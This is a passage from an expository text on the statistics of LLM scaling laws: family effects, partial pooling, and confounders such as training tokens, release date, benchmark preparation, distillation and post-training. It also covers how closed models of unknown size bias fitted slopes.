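A second experiment kept the two smallest siblings in the fit, just enough to give each family its own slope as well. The separate slopes led to larger errors. For Qwen2, the family's own curve missed by 18.5 points on average, compared with 5.9 for Sloth with two skills. For Falcon the errors were 20.3 and 5.2, and for Yi-1.5 they were 6.5 and 2.1. Qwen2's two smallest models have 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and its largest has 72 billion. Extending a line through the two smallest to the largest multiplies any error in the difference between the two smallest by about 3.5.

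Sloth still needs data from another model in the same family, as Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge, and its trained neural network may perform poorly on a model unlike any in the data. They found that a version with a shared intercept, which would be a single law for all families, was a good alternative on some benchmarks. The errors in the table are a reason for caution, since they range from 5.8 to 17 points even though the fit included one member of each family.

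### Treating family effects as a distribution

Model families in public leaderboards often have fewer than three members. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) assembled 285 models in 170 families, or 1.7 models per family, because they counted each fine-tuned version as a separate family. Fitting separate intercepts for four skills in every family would take 680 constants, so they used partial pooling instead. Each family's four intercepts are treated as a draw from a single normal distribution with a mean of zero, and the fit estimates how strongly the four are correlated. All families share the same slopes on N and D, as in Sloth. The researchers also model the scatter of scores with a beta distribution, like the one behind Epoch AI's index.

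Each skill is tied to a benchmark to fix its meaning, and the standard deviation of the family effects is set to 1, so family differences can be expressed as differences in model size. If the slope of a skill on ln N is b, being one standard deviation above the average family raises that skill as much as making the model e^(1/b) times larger. The last column below gives this factor for models trained on 1 trillion tokens, where the interaction between N and D drops out.

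| Skill and its benchmark | Slope on ln N (standard error) | Slope on ln D (standard error) | Size ratio worth one standard deviation of family effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.43 (0.05) | 0.77 (0.09) | 10 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 0.19 (0.06) | 0.32 (0.09) | 190 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 0.84 (0.06) | 0.38 (0.08) | 3.3 |
| Logic and language (BBH) | 0.66 (0.11) | 0.45 (0.15) | 4.6 |

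An ordinary difference between families therefore has the same effect as making a model several times larger, or ten times larger for mathematics. The figure for instruction following is so high because developers teach that skill mostly in post-training, whatever the model's size. It is also imprecise, since the slope is only about three and a half times its standard error. Common sense depends most on N relative to family, so a test like HellaSwag should give the clearest relation to size as long as the models aren't near the maximum score.

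The framework also gives prediction intervals, which neither Ruan and colleagues nor Maia Polo and colleagues provide. Cai and colleagues repeatedly draw plausible values for the slopes and other constants, draw the family effect given the scores of the family's known members, and draw a score for the new model. The interval is the middle 95% of these simulated scores. They tested it on about ten withheld models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, keeping smaller models from the same families in the fit. Nearly all the observed scores fell inside the intervals, which were tight on most benchmarks but wide on GPQA and on MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories, where scores don't rise cleanly with N. Most of the width came from the scatter of individual scores, not from uncertainty about the constants, so adding models would narrow the intervals only slightly.

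The result is encouraging, but wide intervals make high coverage easier to achieve, and about ten related models are not enough to establish whether a nominal 95% interval is right 95% of the time or only 85%.

The two laws also disagree about what the skills depend on, although they share several authors and much of their data. In Sloth, reasoning depends mainly on N and hardly on D. Cai and colleagues find that mathematics, which was part of Sloth's reasoning skill, depends more on D. The two papers therefore reach very different conclusions about how to spend a fixed amount of compute. With 1.9 × 10²³ operations, Sloth's best model for reasoning has 72 billion parameters and 0.45 trillion training tokens. With 2.5 × 10²³, Cai and colleagues' best model for mathematics has 2.8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. For common sense, the papers disagree just as much in the opposite direction.

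Differences in how the papers define the skills and which models they include may explain part of this, and the treatment of families probably matters too. In about half of the families that Ruan and colleagues collected, every size was trained on the same number of tokens. A free intercept for each family completely absorbs the effect of D in those families, so Sloth can estimate it only from the rest. Partial pooling also uses comparisons between families, and a family trained on more tokens is often newer and better in other ways. This affects the slope on N less, because N varies within nearly every family with more than one member. Neither paper's allocation looks like sound advice for training. When the interaction term is small, the formula favours putting all extra compute into whichever input has the larger slope, so most of the recommended models lie at the edges of the data.

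### How much slopes vary

Both laws assume that capability rises with size at the same rate in every family. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, measured how far slopes differ across more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. Their regression is a partially pooled one with more kinds of group than family:

s = μ + β·x + Σ(u_g + v_g·x) + e

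The groups g are the architecture, the benchmark, the contributor who submitted the model, the type of post-training, and combinations of these. Each group has its own shift in height u and in slope v, and the fit estimates how widely each kind of shift varies. In a version of the fit that left out model size, differences in benchmark difficulty accounted for 43% of the variance in scores, contributors for 9%, architecture for 4% and type of post-training for 2%. Combinations of groups and unexplained variation made up the rest. The contributor label stands for many unrecorded choices about data and tuning, so the 9% does not measure the effect of who uploaded the model.

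Hardy and colleagues define the reliability of the scaling law as β², the square of the average slope, divided by the sum of β² and the total variance of the slope shifts. They get 0.53, which means that the standard deviation of the slope across combinations of groups is about 95% of the average slope. If slopes follow a normal distribution, about one combination in seven has a negative slope, meaning that larger models score lower.

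Differences between benchmarks cause the largest part of that variation, and fitting to a single capability score avoids much of it. When the variance is split by source, the slope varies by 52% of its average between benchmarks, 39% between contributors and 34% between architectures. If the average gain were 10 points per tenfold increase in size, about two thirds of architectures would gain between 6.6 and 13.4 points. A common slope is therefore a usable approximation when families have only a few members, but extending it over a factor of 100 in size would produce a typical error of about 7 points from differences between architectures alone.

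The relation looks far more stable in a different analysis, which separates general ability from skill specific to each benchmark. General ability rises steeply with size, and the slope has a reliability of 0.97. After accounting for general ability, benchmark-specific skill hardly depends on size, except on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This supports regressing a general capability score on N instead of averaging slopes over raw benchmark scores. The 0.97 reliability doesn't mean that 97% of the variation between families has gone. Hardy and colleagues warn that the two reliabilities are not directly interchangeable. The first reflects differences in slope between groups, while the second comes from repeated samples of test questions in a statistical model that already adjusts for contributors and post-training.

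A sample of 4,000 models also contains much less information than 4,000 independent models would. Many submissions are fine-tuned or merged versions of a few base models, and a fit that ignores this gives standard errors that are too small. If 50 fine-tunes of the same base model share half their variation, they provide about as much information for estimating an average as two independent models. A few popular families can then dominate the pooled line while adding very little new evidence.

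### Leaving out a model or a family

The shared ancestry of models also affects how to test a law. The usual test is to fit the law to some models and measure its errors on the rest. In the two-family example, if an analyst withholds only the newer family's 100-billion-parameter model, the family's other two models determine its intercept, and the law correctly predicts 60. If the analyst withholds the whole newer family, only the older family's line remains, and its predictions of 20, 30 and 40 are each 20 points too low.

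Both tests are valid, but they estimate different errors. Suppose models vary around their family's line with standard deviation σ, and the heights of the families' lines vary with standard deviation τ. If we ignore uncertainty about the slope and the overall average, the prediction error for a new model in a family with n known members has variance σ²(1 + 1/n). For the first model of a new family, the variance is τ² + σ². If σ is 3 points and τ is 10, the 95% interval is about ±7 points for a family with three known members and ±20 points for a new family. With a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in size, 20 points corresponds to a hundredfold difference in size.

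Random splits of a leaderboard nearly always test the easier case, predicting a model from a known family, because most withheld models have siblings in the data used for the fit. Fine-tuned versions make prediction easier still, since they can be nearly identical to the withheld model. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore removed the instruction-tuned family from the fit when they tested the base family, and vice versa. Cai and colleagues removed every model of the same size that was derived from or related to the one under test. But both groups deliberately kept smaller siblings, so their errors and intervals apply to predicting the next member of a known family.

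Ruan and colleagues split their models by compute, with the small Llama 2 in the fit and the large one in the test. This tests extrapolation to larger models but not to new families. Some of the 20 later models came from developers absent from the original data, such as AI21 Labs, which makes Jamba. Even for these models, the test didn't require estimating an unknown family intercept, because each prediction started from the model's own benchmark scores.

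An analyst can measure the error for unknown families by withholding each family in turn, together with all its derivatives, and predicting its members from N and D alone. The precision of the estimated error depends on the number of families, however many models each contains. If family heights follow a normal distribution, the estimate of τ has a standard error of about 16% with 21 families and 35% with five.

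For a family with no known member, partial pooling uses the height of an average family as the best guess, with an interval that includes the full spread between families. A pooled line gives a similar best guess, but its interval is usually too narrow because it treats siblings as independent evidence. Separate intercepts give no estimate unless the analyst makes an assumption about the missing intercept. One tested sibling of known size greatly narrows the interval because it replaces most of τ with σ.

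The wide interval for a new family is valid only if that family resembles a random draw from the families in the fit. Cai and colleagues describe their families as a working grouping, not a probability sample. Developers keep improving their methods, so a new family is likely to outperform the average older one. A law fitted to families from 2022 to 2024 would then underestimate a 2026 model of the same size, and its 95% interval, centred on the old average, would miss more than 5% of the time.

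## Separating the effect of size from differences in training

A family effect accounts for everything that a family's models have in common, including the developer's skill and usually the release date, but not for differences between models within the family. Developers often train their larger models on more text, use them to help train the smaller ones, or release only the sizes that turned out well, and each of these practices changes the estimated slope on N.

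A standard result on omitted variables gives the size of the distortion. Suppose the score depends on x = log₁₀ N and on one other variable, z:

s = a + b·x + c·z + e

A regression of s on x alone gives, on average, a slope of b + c·d, where d is the change in z that goes with a tenfold increase in N among the models in the fit. If z improves scores, the slope is too steep when larger models have more of it and too shallow when smaller models do. The same formula holds with family intercepts, but d then reflects only differences between models in the same family, so the intercepts remove the bias completely only if z doesn't vary with size within families.

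### Training tokens

Many developers now train far past the 20 or so tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) puts frontier models at up to 100 times that ratio. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens is also close to 100 times. The table compares it with a model of Chinchilla's size and training, using both sets of constants for Hoffmann's formula.

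| Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Loss, published constants | Loss, re-fitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.4 | 175 | 2.028 | 2.066 |
| 8 | 15 | 1,875 | 1.949 | 2.022 |
| 70 | 1.4 | 20 | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 70 | 15 | 214 | 1.857 | 1.930 |

With the published constants, the small model trained on 15 trillion tokens has a predicted loss 0.012 higher than the large model trained on 1.4 trillion. If both were trained on the same number of tokens, the gap would be 0.091, so an analyst who had only those two models and ignored the difference in training tokens would find about an eighth of the true effect of size.

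These losses are extrapolations, so they are unreliable to the second decimal place. Hoffmann's runs stopped at around 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of 15 trillion, and the formula is least accurate for models trained on far too many tokens for their size. The two sets of constants also give different estimates of how much the extra text helps. The heavily trained 8-billion-parameter model matches a 47-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens under the published constants, but only an 18-billion-parameter model under the re-fitted ones.

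The bias can go in either direction. When families that specialize in small models train them longest, D falls as N rises across the pooled data, and the fitted slope is too shallow. Within a family that follows Hoffmann's advice, D rises with N, and the slope is too steep. Family intercepts account for differences between families but do not remove this bias within a family.

Adding log D to the regression can't reliably separate the effects of N and D when developers raise both together. If every model in the data has exactly 20 tokens per parameter, log D is just log N plus a constant. Suppose the true effects are 6 points per tenfold increase in N and 4 per tenfold increase in D. Scores then rise by 10 points when both increase tenfold, and slopes of 10 and 0, or 0 and 10, fit as well as the true slopes of 6 and 4. Statisticians call this collinearity. When the correlation is high but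 not perfect, the regression gives separate estimates, but they are very imprecise. With the same scatter and number of models, a correlation of 0.95 between log N and log D makes the standard error of each slope 3.2 times as large as it would be with no correlation, and a correlation of 0.99 makes it 7 times as large.

Regressing on compute C instead of on parameters N and tokens D assumes that log N and log D have equal slopes, because log C = log 6 + log N + log D. Data in which the ratio of tokens to parameters varies across otherwise similar models would help separate the two effects, but few developers publish such models.

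### Release date and the Densing Law

Newer models tend to do better than older ones of the same size. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how fast this advantage grows. They define a model's capability density as

ρ = N̂(S)/N

where N is its actual parameter count and N̂(S) is the number of parameters that a reference model would need to reach the same benchmark score S. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

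Xiao and colleagues estimated N̂ using two fitted curves. For the first, they trained small reference models, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted the loss on the benchmarks' answers as a function of N and D. Most of these models scored no better than chance, so the researchers used stronger open models to fit the second, an S-curve from loss to benchmark score. They then used the second curve to convert a model's score into a loss, and the first to convert that loss into a size, with D set at 1 trillion tokens.

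They applied this to 29 open base models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The highest density available at time t, ρ_max, grew exponentially, following ln ρ_max = At + B with A ≈ 0.007 per day and an R² of about 0.93. This gives a doubling time of ln 2 / 0.007 ≈ 99 days, or 3.3 months. They cite MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, which performs about as well as Mistral-7B, a model released four months earlier with nearly three times as many parameters.

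If that rate applied to all models, date would be a very large confounder. Several things suggest that it overstates how fast a typical model improves at a given size. The rate describes the best model so far, and that record can rise simply because developers release more models. Because D is fixed, density also counts longer training as an improvement. With Hoffmann's published constants, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens matches an 82-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion, so its density is about 10 even though nothing in the recipe has improved. With the re-fitted constants, its density is still 2.9. The reference curve is also a long extrapolation, since the longest reference run would have used about 50 billion tokens.

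Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the growth rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference model. The dependence is strong, since *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that density had risen on reasoning benchmarks but factual recall at a given size showed no trend over time.

Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains hardly interacted, so multiplying them gives a total factor of roughly 44 over six years, which means compute efficiency doubled about every 13 months. Because they set the compute themselves, these gains can't be the result of longer training.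 But their models were tiny, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for large ones.

### Separating compute, date and developer

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* separates these influences with a single regression. In it, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted

log-odds of MMLU-Pro score = β₀ + β·log₁₀ C + δ_period + ν_developer + e

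The analysis estimates training compute as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, and corrects the scores for guessing. It divides release dates into three periods. Ten large developers each have their own intercept, and the rest fall into three groups by the average compute of their models. The analysis excludes reasoning models because the data don't include the compute they use when answering.

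A tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. Dividing a period or developer effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts the effect into an equivalent multiple of compute. The last period's effect is 0.69, so a model from the first period would have needed 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute to reach the same score. The developer multiples range from 2.3 for DeepSeek to about 61 for Nvidia, relative to small developers.

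The factor of 7.5 is less reliable than it looks. The middle period's effect is 0.70, slightly higher than the last period's, so all the measured progress happened between the first period and the second. Among the 122 models from large developers, the last period's effect falls to 0.31 (standard error 0.23), which is equivalent to a factor of 2.2 and compatible with no progress.

| Estimate of efficiency gains | Doubling time (months) |
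|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, best density among 29 models | 3.3 |
| Mertens and colleagues, all 809 models | 7 |
| Patel and Han, controlled training runs | 13 |
| Mertens and colleagues, large developers only | 17 |

The Mertens rows convert the factors of 7.5 and 2.2 using the roughly 20 months between the midpoints of the first and last periods. If the doubling time were 7 months and the true slope were 10 points per tenfold increase in size, scores at a fixed size would rise by about 5 points a year. A regression without dates would then give a slope of 15 if models ten times larger were on average a year newer, and 5 if they were a year older.

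Family intercepts deal with this well if the developer released all the sizes at about the same time, but not if the analyst groups Llama 2 and Llama 3 as one Meta family. When each family has a single release date, the intercepts already account for all the variation in date, so the analyst can't estimate date effects as well. This doesn't matter if only the slope on size is of interest.

A separate intercept for each developer, as in this regression, removes much less of the difference in training. Among the ten large developers, after adjusting for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency is still 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues suggest fine-tuning, specialization and experimentation as reasons for the gap. Any of these that is correlated with size would still bias the slope.

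The slope also changes with scale. Among the large developers' models, it is 1.10 for those below the median compute and 0.47 for those above it. This affects the paper's best-known conclusion, that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the log-odds rose by 2.5. The regression attributes a rise of 2.9 to compute, partly offset by a negative effect specific to GPT-4.5. With a slope of 0.47, the contribution of compute would be only 1.7. That slope is estimated from only 61 models, but it is arguably more relevant here because both models are large.

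Progress also speeds up at different times for different developers. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. In the long-running LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist points out that this was mostly an acceleration at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Between those dates, a date effect shared by all developers would be wrong for both companies, and so would a constant developer effect. Giving each developer its own date effects would fix this, but there would be few models from which to estimate each effect.

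### Training on the test task

Some apparent progress may come from preparing models for the benchmarks. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) study training practices that draw on knowledge of a benchmark but not on its questions. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer text to pre-training, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results in small trials. They regard such preparation as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but its use differs between models.

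They tested 56 base models from 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted

A = α·max(0, log C − c₀) + θ·New + r

A is accuracy, r is the chance score, c₀ is the compute at which a model begins to beat chance, and New is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others. The coefficient θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute, which was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

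To correct for this, they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material before testing, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and θ fell to 0.5 points on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. Compute also predicted the scores better, with R² rising from 0.94 to 0.99 on MMLU and from 0.90 to 0.96 on GSM8K.

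Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested whether preparation could produce a gap of this kind by fine-tuning only some copies of the older models. Those copies scored 9 points higher than the others on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. Fine-tuning both groups then reduced the difference to 0.6 points on each test.

The result casts doubt on part of the date effect in the other studies. All the progress measured by Mertens and colleagues falls at the boundary between September and October 2023, close to the November cutoff here, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that the problem extends to MMLU-Pro. The Densing Law also relies on MMLU and on mathematics tests. Still, the newer models' advantage may not have been superficial, because hundreds of thousands of worked mathematics problems may teach a model some real mathematics, which the newer models may have learned earlier. The experiment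 shows that a modest amount of task-related training can close the gap, so the effects of date and test preparation are hard to tell apart in benchmark scores.

How task-related training affects the size slope depends on which models received it. If recent small models had the most, a pooled slope is too shallow. A family intercept removes the average advantage of a family with more of this training, but it can't remove a change in the curve's shape. Without the training, small models guess on MMLU and scores start to rise only at a certain scale, whereas the training makes the rise begin at a much smaller scale. Two families with equally good large models can therefore have quite different slopes. For most closed models, nobody outside the developer can apply the same correction.

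### Contamination and distillation

Contamination is a different problem, in which the training data contains the test questions or close copies of them. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) makes the same distinction between memorizing test samples and overtraining on the type of task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues investigated which of the two explains the newer models' lead. Newer models had no significant advantage on ARC and HellaSwag, tests of school science and common sense, under the usual method, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as on MMLU, a large gap appeared. The questions were the same in both versions, so memorization is an unlikely cause.

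Contamination could still distort the slope on N in other data. Larger models memorize more of the text they see, so if a whole family trained on the same leaked questions, its largest members would probably gain the most and the slope would be too steep. A family intercept would remove only the average gain. Developers can search their training data for leaks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and questions with the same meaning. Outsiders can't run this check on models whose training data are secret, including most open-weight models.

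Distillation usually works in the opposite direction. A developer trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student benefits from the teacher's size and compute, but its N and C include neither. Suppose a family has models of 7 and 70 billion parameters that would differ by 10 points if the developer trained them separately. If distillation adds 3 points to the smaller model, the measured slope drops from 10 to 7 points per tenfold increase in parameters. A family intercept can't correct this, because it shifts both models' scores equally.

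There is little direct evidence on the size of this effect. Xiao and colleagues found that pruned and distilled models usually had a lower density than the larger models they came from. This doesn't show how much distillation helps small models, because that would require comparing each one with a model of the same size trained without a teacher.

Distillation also affects comparisons between developers. Microsoft has one of the highest developer factors in the Mertens regression, at 60, and part of that may come from uncounted compute used to produce the Phi models' synthetic training text. Training practice also varies within a company. Microsoft AI (2026) lists "learned, not inherited" capabilities as a design principle for its model MAI-Thinking-1, while conceding that distillation is faster. A single Microsoft intercept would therefore not correctly describe either the Phi models or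 MAI-Thinking-1.

### Post-training and the laboratories' loss curves

Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess how much of a closed model's capability came from pre-training and how much from post-training. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pre-training losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposed using loss as a common measure for safety standards. Anthropic's curve followed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also discussed the drawbacks of relying on loss.

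Pre-training loss's main drawback here is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards a model for good answers. The figures below come from Kaplan's article, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary. AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 130 |
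| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models' scores differ by 10 points, with almost no difference in loss. At OpenAI, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses differ by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than either, but scores 12 points lower than o3. A straight line fitted to the four OpenAI models accounts for less than 1% of the variation in their scores. The two without large-scale training in reasoning do follow the expected order, with GPT-4.5 scoring 10 points higher than GPT-4o.

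In this example, post-training hides the benefit of size. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the parameter counts, but GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI then concentrated its post-training on a smaller model, because testing post-training methods on large models is slow and expensive and the company was under pressure to release something. If other developers do the same, the newest post-training will appear first in smaller models, and a slope fitted to all the models together will be too shallow. Giving OpenAI its own intercept would not correct this, because both models are OpenAI's. Family intercepts do help if a family is defined more narrowly, as a set of models of different sizes that all got the same post-training.

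One remedy is to fit only base models, as Ruan and colleagues did. This approach has become less reliable because some developers now include instruction data in pre-training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo as examples. Another remedy is to add the type of post-training to the regression as a variable, but a label such as "reasoning model" covers everything from a brief fine-tune to months of reinforcement learning.

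The loss curves also show that the balance between pre-training and post-training can shift. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, almost the same as o3's. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Pre-training then sped up, according to METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the releases and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards.

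Capability indices have no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR researchers, who suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that using them better can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. So the relation between loss and capability changes over time, and a slope for model size fitted to one period may not hold in the next.

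OpenAI measured loss on a small held-out part of its own code and Anthropic used different data, so the values on their curves can't be compared directly. Mowshowitz is also concerned that OpenAI's series may not correct for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Both companies plot loss against time, so although the curves help to measure a confounder, they don't show how loss depends on size. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot against training compute, and a plot against N would be more useful still.

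### Which models developers publish

A regression can include only the models that developers choose to publish. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's charts are rare in including three internal models that the company had not released, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scores well above its best public model. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased model.

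The bias depends on how developers choose which models to release. Suppose models with 1 billion parameters score 40 on average and models with 10 billion score 50, with a standard deviation of 5 points in each group. If developers release only models that score above 40, half the small models are left out, and the released ones average 44. Nearly all the large models score above 40, so their average stays close to 50. The estimated slope therefore falls from 10 points per tenfold increase in parameters to 6.3.

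A different release rule reverses the bias. Large models are expensive to run, so a developer may release one only if it clearly beats the smaller model in its family. If the larger model must be at least 8 points ahead, the average gap among published pairs is 14.4 points, although the true average is still 10. Family intercepts don't correct this bias, because they rely on differences within families, and the developer selected on those differences.

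How often either rule operates is unknown because nobody outside the company has seen the models that would provide the evidence. Developers could settle much of this by publishing the scores of abandoned models without releasing the weights.

### What an adjusted slope means

If an analyst adds tokens, date, developer, post-training and distillation to the regression, the slope on log N is the expected difference in score between two published models that match on all of these variables and differ tenfold in size. This equals the effect of size only if nothing left out of the regression varies with N. Data quality is the most worrying omission, because Patel and Han's experiments suggest that it matters more than the model recipe, and developers disclose little about it.

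Even a perfect adjustment that holds D fixed measures only the effect of adding parameters, which is smaller than what a developer gains by scaling parameters and text together. A fair comparison also requires tuning the learning rate and batch size separately for each model size. Porian and colleagues found that the best values change with size, so two models of different sizes trained with identical settings aren't equally well trained.

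To isolate the effect of size, one laboratory would need to train models of several sizes on the same text for the same number of tokens, tune the training settings for each size, avoid distillation from a teacher model, apply the same post-training and publish every result. It would also need to repeat runs at each size to reduce the effect of random variation. If scores from runs that differ only in their random start have a standard deviation of 2 points, a single run at each of two sizes, one ten times the other, gives a slope with a standard error of 2.8 points per tenfold increase in size. Three runs at each size reduce that error to 1.6 points. Repeating the experiment with different token counts and training recipes would show how much the slope depends on them.

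Among existing models, the nearest substitute for a controlled experiment is a family whose developer trained every size from scratch on the same number of tokens and released the base models together. Fitting a regression with family intercepts to only these families discards most of the available models and still requires assuming that each developer published every size it trained. But it avoids more of the biases than a regression on all the models with a long list of controls.

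## Including closed models whose size is unknown

Many of the strongest models can't be included directly in a regression on size, because their developers keep the parameter count N secret. An analyst can drop these models, fill in an estimated size, or predict their capability from other scores instead. Dropping them or filling in a size still allows an estimate of how capability depends on N, though each introduces its own errors. Predicting capability from other scores requires no guess about N, but can't show how capability depends on it.

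### Leaving closed models out

Whether dropping closed models biases the slope depends on why developers keep sizes secret. If secrecy depends only on size, dropping them does not bias the slope. For example, sixty models might be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters, with scores that rise by 10 points per tenfold increase in parameter count and a scatter of 5 points. If developers hide the size of every model above 100 billion, forty models remain. Their slope is still 10 on average, but its standard error rises from 0.75 to 1.4 because there are fewer models over a shorter range. The analyst must also assume that the line stays straight beyond 100 billion. That is doubtful, because Mertens and colleagues found in their regression that the slope on compute was less than half as steep for large developers' bigger models.

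Secrecy about model size biases the fitted slope when it depends on the model's score. Suppose equal numbers of models have 10, 100 and 1,000 billion parameters and score 40, 50 and 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 5 in each group. If developers hide the size of every model that scores above 55, nearly all the smallest models stay in the sample, but only the lowest-scoring 16% of the largest do, and these average 52. The fitted slope falls from 10 to 7.2 points per tenfold increase in parameters. Something like this may well happen in practice, since developers have the most to protect when a model is unusually good.

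Whether a model's size is secret can also depend on who developed it. Suppose closed developers' models score 5 points higher than open ones at any size and are on average ten times larger. Fitting only the open models gives the correct slope of 10. Including the closed models with perfectly known sizes, but without their own intercept, would raise the slope to 12.5 if half the models were closed and log sizes had a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. Adding models can therefore increase bias. The line fitted to open models would still predict closed models' scores 5 points too low, and anyone using it to estimate a closed model's size from its score would overestimate N about threefold.

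Data on small models are also incomplete. Epoch AI notes that models trained with less compute are less likely to meet its criteria for notable models or to have public documentation. If a small model needs an exceptional result to enter the database, the fitted slope is too shallow, as it is when developers release only their best small models.

### What errors in size do to the slope

Estimating the sizes of closed models restores the range of sizes in the fit but adds error to the predictor, log N. Random errors in log N flatten the fitted slope, while random errors in the scores would only make it less precise.

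Suppose the true slope is 10 points per decade of N (a decade is a factor of ten), and true sizes have a standard deviation of 0.5 decades. The estimates add independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 decades, a factor of two. The variance of the estimated sizes is then 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.34, of which only 0.25 is real variation in size. The fitted slope is, on average,

10 × 0.25/0.34 ≈ 7.4

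The models with the largest estimated sizes tend to be ones that the analyst has overestimated. A model that appears ten times larger than average is really about 5.4 times larger, so it scores 7.4 points above average, not 10. Statisticians call this attenuation. Collecting more models with equally poor estimates doesn't correct it, because the fit still gives 7.4, with less uncertainty.

Attenuation is weaker if most sizes are exact. If only a random quarter of the models had estimated sizes, the slope would be 9.2. Family intercepts can make attenuation worse, because they remove the real differences in size between families and leave the errors. If true sizes within families vary by only 0.3 decades, the same as the errors, the slope halves to 5. But if one wrong assumption shifted all of a family's estimates by the same factor, the intercept removes that error completely.

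An analyst who knows how large the errors are can undo the attenuation by dividing 7.4 by 0.25/0.34, which gives a slope of about 10. But the correction is sensitive to the assumed size of the errors. If the analyst assumes a standard deviation of 0.4 decades when it is really 0.3, the corrected slope is 13.9.

Some errors in estimated size don't flatten the line. An analyst who knows only a model's class might assign it the average size of that class. These estimates vary less than the true sizes, and their errors are unrelated to the estimates themselves. Such errors add scatter but leave the slope right on average, provided the classes are related to scores only through size.

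Errors that all go in one direction instead shift the closed models relative to the open ones. If the analyst overestimates the size of every closed model twofold and gets every open model right, each closed model sits 0.3 decades too far to the right. With a slope of 10 points per decade, it looks about 3 points less capable for its size than it is. A separate intercept for closed models would absorb the whole error, and a reader could easily mistake that intercept for evidence of worse training. Without it, some of the error goes into the slope. If half the models are closed and they are on average ten times larger than the open ones, with the same spread within each group as before, a slope of 10 falls to about 8.6.

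### Sizes guessed from capability

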